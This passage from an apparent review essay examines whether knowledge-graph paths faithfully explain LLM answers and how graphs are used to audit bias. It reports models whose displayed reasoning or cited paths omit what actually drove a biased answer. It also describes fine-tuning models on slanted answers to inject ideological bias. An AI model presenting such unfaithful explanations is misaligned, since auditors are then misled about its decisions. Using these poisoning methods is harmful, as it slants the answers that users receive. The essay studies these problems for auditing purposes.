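The restriction guarantees that a path exists in the graph, but not that the model used it to reach the answer. Like RoG, GCR trains its path-writing model on the shortest paths to known answers, so the model learns to write paths that end at the answer it predicts. Suppose a graph contains one path from a job candidate to "interview" through her experience, and another to "reject" through a gap in her employment. If the model is more likely to answer "reject" before it writes a path, it can write the one through the gap, and the restriction will allow it.

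A model may base its answer on something other than the path it displays, even if it writes the path first. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which hidden cues changed models' answers, but the reasoning the models wrote before answering often didn't mention those cues. Graph paths are a more restricted form of reasoning, and a model that can mention only facts recorded in the graph cannot mention a cue outside it.

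### When the graph contradicts the model

When the graph is accurate, a model's memory and the displayed path usually lead to the same answer, so nobody can tell which one produced it. Researchers can find out by changing the graph so that the two lead to different answers.

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows the graph by changing the graph for 4,028 multiple-choice questions, such as which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. In one version of the graph, the path leads to the euro. In another, it leads to the French franc, so the model should answer "French franc". A third version lacks a necessary link, so the model should choose "Insufficient information to answer".

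A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters chose the answer its graph supported 60.9% of the time when the graph was true and 42.4% when it was altered. The questions, the options and the form of the path were the same, so information from the model's training probably accounts for most of the difference. When the link was missing from the graph, the model's answers indicated a lack of information in only 54.6% of cases, even though nearly all of these graphs contained the words "Unknown entity" as a clue.

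Pham and colleagues also gave the model notes on which facts were relevant to the question. The notes raised accuracy by 7.6 points on the altered graphs but lowered it from 55.4% to 47.4% on graphs with a missing link. Pointing out relevant facts apparently made the model more likely to answer, even when those facts didn't justify an answer.

Dell'Oro tested systems that display paths by altering the answers to 1,462 questions throughout their graphs. The changes were slight, significant or comical, or replaced the answer with a meaningless string of characters. The table covers only questions that GPT-4.1-nano answered correctly without a graph and for which the system found a path to the altered answer. "Followed" means that the final answer matched the altered graph, and "kept" means that the model gave the original answer. The remaining answers matched neither.

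| Alteration | RoG: followed | RoG: kept | GCR: followed | GCR: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 57% | 26% | 72% | 11% |
| Significant | 46% | 24% | 59% | 13% |
| Comical | 50% | 31% | 69% | 12% |
| Meaningless string | 8% | 50% | 28% | 28% |

When the model followed the altered graph, the graph must have influenced the answer. But RoG kept its original answer in about a quarter of the cases even after slight alterations, and the path to the altered answer cannot have produced that original answer. A reader would notice the mismatch, because the path ends at a different entity from the answer. With an accurate graph, the path and the answer would agree, so the reader could not tell that the model had relied on memory.

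GCR did better than RoG, but it also gave the answering model ten paths instead of three, so its valid paths may not fully explain the difference. The full GPT-4.1 model, which Dell'Oro tested on only 86 questions, was not clearly more likely to follow the graph. With RoG and meaningless strings, it gave the original answer 67% of the time. On the altered graphs, the prompt contained a correct path in 70% to 86% of errors, so finding the right path was rarely the main problem.

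These percentages are approximate. The scoring counted an answer as a match if it contained the expected name or was contained in it. When Dell'Oro checked 100 supposedly wrong answers that the models gave without a graph, 44 were valid.

Other experiments show that triples affect current models' answers. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, gave twelve models a text and a set of triples. On simple questions, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 90 when both sources were correct. The score fell to 47 when the triples were false and to 68 when the text was false. Models that answered immediately tended to follow the triples, while step-by-step reasoning could shift models towards the text.

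How much a model relies on the graph depends partly on what it already knows. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a graph from an unrelated question and let them use their own knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, their F1 score was 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions they couldn't. Because the unrelated graph did not contradict the true answer, the experiment measures how well models recall answers without useful facts, not how well they resist false ones.

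Canedo also scored the models' cited evidence separately from their answers. Filling the graph with facts from an unrelated question, while keeping the path to the answer, left accuracy unchanged but lowered the share of cited triples that matched the graph from 91.4% to 88.8%. Making the models list their evidence before answering raised this share by 2.8 points but slightly lowered accuracy. The accuracy of a model's answers and the accuracy of its citations can therefore change independently.

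### Removing the facts a system cites

Corrupting a graph tests a system's general reliance on the graph's facts. Researchers can test a single explanation by removing only what it cites. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, did this with an AI agent that searches a graph step by step. The agent visited an average of about 12 entities per question and cited about 2.

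| Graph available to the agent | Correct answers, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Full graph | 19 |
| Without the cited entities | 9 |
| Without the same number of random uncited entities | 21 |
| Without the entities it visited but did not cite | 17 |
| Only the cited entities | 17 |

The cited entities clearly mattered, because removing random ones did no harm. But 6 of the 19 originally correct answers stayed correct without the cited entities, so the agent could reach those answers another way. Entities it visited but did not cite may also have contributed, though a difference of two questions could easily be chance.

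Stricter citation rules did not make the citations more complete. One version of the agent, which had to submit its evidence before its answer, got 20 questions right with the full graph but only 7 with just the entities it had cited. A log of everything the agent visited may therefore be more useful than its citations for auditing bias. For example, an agent could look up a candidate's sex but cite only her work history.

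### A harmless path beside a stereotyped answer

In the BBQ question about the girl and the boy who stay behind after a maths lesson, a graph might contain only these facts:

- (girl, stayed after, maths lesson)
- (boy, stayed after, maths lesson)

A model might answer that the girl is bad at maths and display the first triple. That path is true and contains no prejudice, but it is not a reason to choose the girl over the boy. An auditor who checked only whether the path exists in the graph would approve the explanation.

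Results on famous people and places may understate this problem. Canedo's models relied almost entirely on the graph when they couldn't answer from memory. A hiring model may rely on it less, because a stereotype can lead the model to favor a job candidate even when it has no stored facts about that person.

Researchers could detect harmless paths that accompany biased decisions by adding the removal test to a comparison of paired job applications. They would record each pair's decisions and displayed paths over several runs, then remove the displayed path from both graphs and run the system again. As a control, they would remove a path of the same length that the system hadn't displayed.

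The next table shows invented interview rates for two systems. Greg and Emily have identical qualifications, and both systems display the path through the candidates' work experience.

| Facts available | System A: Greg | System A: Emily | System B: Greg | System B: Emily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Displayed path removed | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Another path removed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

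The two systems look the same when all the facts are available. In system A, removing the path changes almost nothing and the gap of 0.30 remains, so neither the decisions nor the bias depended on the path. In system B, removing the path eliminates the gap. System B did use the path, and it used it unequally, because the same experience raised Greg's chances by 0.40 and Emily's by only 0.10.

Removing a path may not change a model's answer, even if the model used that path, because other facts can support the same answer. Researchers should therefore also contradict the path, for example by changing "shift supervisor" to "no previous employment" everywhere in the graph.

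Contradictory graphs also allow a direct measurement of how far a stereotype overrides the facts:

override = rate of following paths that fit the stereotype − rate of following paths that go against it

The test could use the BBQ questions that include the answer, with the deciding sentence rewritten as a triple. Suppose a model gives the graph's answer 95% of the time when the graph identifies the girl as the one who struggles with maths, and 80% of the time when it identifies the boy. The override is the difference, 15 points. A general tendency to ignore the graph would lower both rates equally, so it would not count as bias.

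## Using knowledge graphs to search for biased answers

A knowledge graph can also help an auditor decide what to ask. Swapping names in a hiring prompt can expose bias, but only if the auditor already suspects it. A model can answer questions on hundreds of thousands of topics, and testing them all is impractical. *Can We Trust a Black-box LLM?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes GMRL-BD, a method that searches a graph of topics and tries to focus its questions on those likely to produce biased answers. It needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models.

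### The topic graph and the spread of bias

The graph comes from Wikipedia's categories and has 871,854 topics and 4,983,336 links. A link connects a topic to a subtopic, such as "politics" to "American politics". Unlike the triples in Freebase or ConceptNet, these links don't contain facts that could support an answer.

The search rests on the hypothesis that a model biased on one topic is likely to be biased on neighbouring topics too. A biased answer about asylum would then be a reason to test "refugee" next. Zhou and colleagues tested this hypothesis by training four copies of Llama-2 to give slanted answers on a chosen topic, one copy each for left-leaning economics, right-leaning economics, authoritarian politics and liberal politics. They counted how often each copy gave biased answers on neighbouring topics, and report that the bias spread.

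The paper describes no comparison with topics far away in the graph, so its result can't show whether bias spreads along the links or appears everywhere. Other experiments suggest that bias can spread to distant topics. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 slanted answers about a single topic, after removing questions that touched on the study's other topics. Both models shifted in the same direction on most of those other topics. For example, right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly to the right on science.

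Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers written in dry academic prose. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment, and even food and holidays, while left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to nonpolitical questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, so the shift was not just a general effect of training.

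Graham and colleagues suspect that the model partly infers what kind of person would write the answers, then answers other questions as that person would. If so, the best topics to test next are those where such a person would have distinctive views, and these may be far apart in Wikipedia's categories. Measuring bias at one, two, five and ten links from the injected topic and comparing it with the unmodified model's would show whether distance in the graph matters.

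### How the agents search

GMRL-BD uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The method has four steps:

1. The software asks the model about a topic and turns the answers into a list of numbers. A small network then mixes in the numbers of neighbouring topics.
2. An agent starts at a random topic and chooses which neighbour to test next.
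3. During training, each move earns a reward that depends on whether the agent found a biased topic and how close it is to another one. The agent learns to predict these rewards.
4. After training, several agents search at once. Each loses points for choosing a topic that another agent has tested, and a coordinator usually moves the agent with the highest predicted reward. An agent that finds a biased topic records it and starts again elsewhere.

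The reward in the third step is

reward = β × biased topics found − α × topics tested + w / (distance to the nearest untested biased topic + 1)

Suppose β is 10, α is 1 and w is 4. Testing an unbiased topic one link away from a biased one earns a reward of 0 − 1 + 4/2 = 1. If the nearest biased topic is seven links away, the reward is 0 − 1 + 4/8 = −0.5. The last term therefore encourages the agent to move towards biased topics before it reaches them. This term is available only during training, because calculating it requires knowing where the biased topics are.

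Zhou and colleagues measure search effort by the number of topics tested, which may understate it. To choose a neighbour, the agent needs numbers for every neighbour, which come from the model's answers on those topics. Training also collects answers for every topic in the graph, so the method saves questions only if trained agents can search models or topics they were not trained on.

### How many biased topics the search found

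To get models with known biases, Zhou and colleagues sampled 22,608 topics from six areas and had GPT-4 write five questions and answers for each. They then contaminated the answers with biased content and trained six open models on them. The table gives the cover rate, which is the percentage of biased topics that the search found, for one agent with at most 100 steps.

| Model | Immigration | Politics | Education | Economy |
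|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 90.3 | 76.7 | 71.6 | 86.0 |
| Vicuna | 78.6 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Falcon | 90.7 | 70.4 | 65.5 | 83.9 |

For simpler searches, the paper reports a "success rate" instead, apparently the percentage of searches that reached a biased topic.

| Search method | Immigration | Culture | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMRL-BD | 89.5 | 91.5 | 96.0 |
| GMRL-BD without the layers that mix in neighbours | 61.8 | 31.9 | 75.0 |
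| Choosing each step at random | 70.5 | 26.5 | 38.0 |
| Depth-first search | 8.3 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another, so it is easy to beat. Random steps are a better comparison. They did fairly well on immigration but poorly on culture and AI, where the trained agents did much better.

The cover rate does not count false alarms, so a method that labeled every topic biased would score 100%. The six search tasks also used graphs of a little over 1,000 topics, a tiny part of the full graph.

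### Are the "biased" labels sound?

In this data set, a topic counts as biased if the model received contaminated answers about it, and every other topic counts as trustworthy by default. If bias spreads to neighbouring topics, many of those default labels must be wrong. The models also had leanings before anyone injected a bias. Chen and colleagues found that the unmodified Llama-2-7B gave left-leaning answers on race and gender, but finding such a leaning would not count as a success for the search.

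The paper's general rule is to ask several questions about a topic and check the answers for misinformation or disinformation. For this check it cites *LLMaAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model to label data. The method was tested on finding names in text and classifying relationships between people, not on recognising bias.

A check for false statements can also miss answers that are accurate but slanted. For example, a model could list only the drawbacks of immigration, or only its benefits, without saying anything false. The paper's own example of a biased answer is false, since it defines a refugee as someone who left home voluntarily for economic reasons. But the injection method comes from *Large Language Model Soft Ideologization via AI-Self-Consciousness* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), where the goal is to slant answers while keeping the facts accurate.

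People checked 300 of the question-and-answer pairs and found bias in 11. The paper doesn't make clear whether they saw the original answers or the contaminated ones. If they saw the originals, nearly all were clean, as intended, but if they saw the contaminated answers, the injected bias was usually too subtle for them to notice, which would cast doubt on the labels.

GMRL-BD also never compares answers about two social groups, so it doesn't measure individual unfairness. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, combine a search over topics with such a comparison. Their system writes a question in versions that differ only in sex, race or religion, gets three answers to each version, and has a language model judge them all together. It then writes more questions in the areas where it has found bias. The score for a question is

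fitness = bias × (1 − relevance/5) × (1 − acknowledgment/5) × (1 − refusal/2)

The judge rates bias, relevance and acknowledgment from 1 to 5, and refusal from 0 to 1. Relevance means how much the group should affect the answer, and acknowledgment means how openly the model discusses the bias. If bias is rated 4, relevance and acknowledgment are each rated 1, and the model doesn't refuse, the fitness is 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56, above the threshold of 1.8. If the group is fully relevant, as it may be in a medical question, the fitness is 0.

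In one case, xAI's Grok-4 drafted an email about dividing shares among three founders. It proposed 40% for a male user but an equal 33% for a female user. Neither proposal contains a false statement, so a check for misinformation would miss the difference. The tests on toxic comments showed that language models can be poor judges of bias, but the model judgements in this study correlated well with those of 47 people. Human annotators also checked the questions in the final test set.

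Political slant is harder to label because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) therefore compares a model with models from other companies. In one version, a judge rates every answer for signs such as evasion, and the deviation is the model's rating minus the median rating of the others. If a model gets 6 out of 7 and the median is 2, the deviation is 4. This comparison can reveal a policy specific to one company, but not a bias that all the models share.

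Even with sound labels, GMRL-BD would show only which topics a model is biased on. An agent's route from "refugee" to "immigration policy" is the order in which it tested topics, unlike a reasoning path, which is supposed to support an answer. The route doesn't show which words triggered the bias or whom it disadvantages. An auditor could use the list of topics to decide where to run swap tests, which would show whom the bias disadvantages.

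### Training a model on a graph

Kumar, Kumar and Shalini (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in LLMs through Knowledge Graph-Augmented Training*, claim that a knowledge graph can help detect and reduce bias. They describe converting the graph into vectors with a graph neural network, joining these to GPT-4's embeddings and training the model further. They hope the structured facts will counteract the stereotypes in ordinary text.

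The paper reports four results. On *Bias in Bios*, the collection of online biographies, "demographic parity" rose by 15% and accuracy by 5%. On COMPAS, a data set about predicting whether defendants will reoffend, "equal opportunity" rose by 10% and racial bias fell by 7%. The text gives no starting values or sample sizes. Demographic parity is the condition that

P(positive prediction | group a) = P(positive prediction | group b)

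A condition is either met or not, so a 15% rise could mean several things. If women got a positive prediction 60% as often as men, that figure might have risen by 15% of itself, to 69%, or by 15 percentage points, to 75%.

Parity is also an odd goal for an occupation classifier. If a larger share of the men than of the women in the data are surgeons, a classifier that labels every biography correctly will violate parity.

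The results also don't show that the graph was responsible. Kumar and colleagues also used counterfactual examples and adversarial training, which trains a second network to predict a person's group and the main model to prevent it from doing so. Both are established ways to reduce bias, and the paper doesn't compare the system with a version that lacks the graph. It doesn't identify the graph either. The abstract lists two data sets of faces, Gender Shades and FairFace, but the methods section omits both and lists another, CelebA. The paper reports no results for any of the three.

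It is unclear how anyone could have trained GPT-4 in this way. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's architecture and training method. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* describes a public interface that accepts a file of training examples and a few settings, with no way to join outside numbers to the model's embeddings. The researchers may have had special access or written the graph out as text, but they describe neither.

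The claim about detection has even less support. Kumar and colleagues measured bias with standard fairness metrics and an existing test set, so the graph seems to have played no part in detecting it. A 2025 workshop paper also found that adding a graph of stereotypes could increase biased output, even in models with safety training.

### Why a graph is not a neutral yardstick

Using a graph to correct a model assumes that the graph is less biased than the model. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, audited the entries for 6.5 million people.

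| Measure | Wikidata | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Women, among people with a stated gender | 28.7% | 50% |
| Western Europe and North America, share of citizenship statements | about 53% | 14% of world population |
| Rural birthplaces, among those classified | 2.5% | 27.4% worldwide |

*Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) found that women made up 15.6% of people with a stated gender. Their share has grown since then but still varies by occupation, from 11.2% of physicists to 81.4% of nurses.

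Today's world population is an imperfect comparison for a database of notable people from every period. Universities and professions excluded women for centuries, so even a complete record of famous physicists would contain mostly men. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, cites evidence that Wikidata reflects real-world gender diversity, whereas Wikipedia amplifies the imbalance.

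Other gaps come from what volunteers choose to record. Ripoll and colleagues report that most editors work only on subjects that interest them, and that many entries contain few facts. Only 1.2% of the people in Kronk's audit had a stated ethnicity, far too few for a reliable comparison of ethnic groups. Missing facts can also disadvantage people. If a graph contains ten facts about one job candidate and two about another, a system that needs a path to "qualified" may find one only for the first. Gaps also limit GMRL-BD, which can search only the topics for which Wikipedia's editors have created categories.

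People also decide which kinds of facts a graph can hold. An ontology is a set of rules about the types of entities and relations that a graph allows. Kraft and Usbeck (2022) point out in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* that an ontology's designers may have to choose whether to class someone as a terrorist or a protester, and how many spouses a person can have. Wikidata has no formally defined ontology, so its volunteers decide these questions case by case, sometimes inconsistently.

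Programs that build graphs from text add their own errors. Kraft and Usbeck describe one name-recognition program that made more mistakes on women's names than on men's, and tests in which several programs did worse on average with non-white names. Another program was better at recognising that a man had a spouse than that a woman did. A graph built this way could leave out more facts about some groups even if the source text covered everyone equally.

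The content of a knowledge graph can also be prejudiced. When researchers turned triples from ConceptNet into sentences and had classifiers rate their tone, the sentences about several entities related to Islam were rated mostly negative. Several of the systems that explain answers with graph paths took their facts from ConceptNet.

Even a knowledge graph with no errors would not be a standard of fairness. Kraft and Usbeck give the example of a graph in which every US president is a man. The record is accurate, but a system that learned from it might falsely predict that a woman cannot become president. In an experiment on part of Freebase, researchers changed a person's recorded gender, retrained a model of the graph and measured how its predictions changed. The resulting bias scores correlated with the actual numbers of men and women in each occupation. The model had learned a true statistic,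 but an employer who used that statistic to assess an applicant would be judging her by how many women already do the job.
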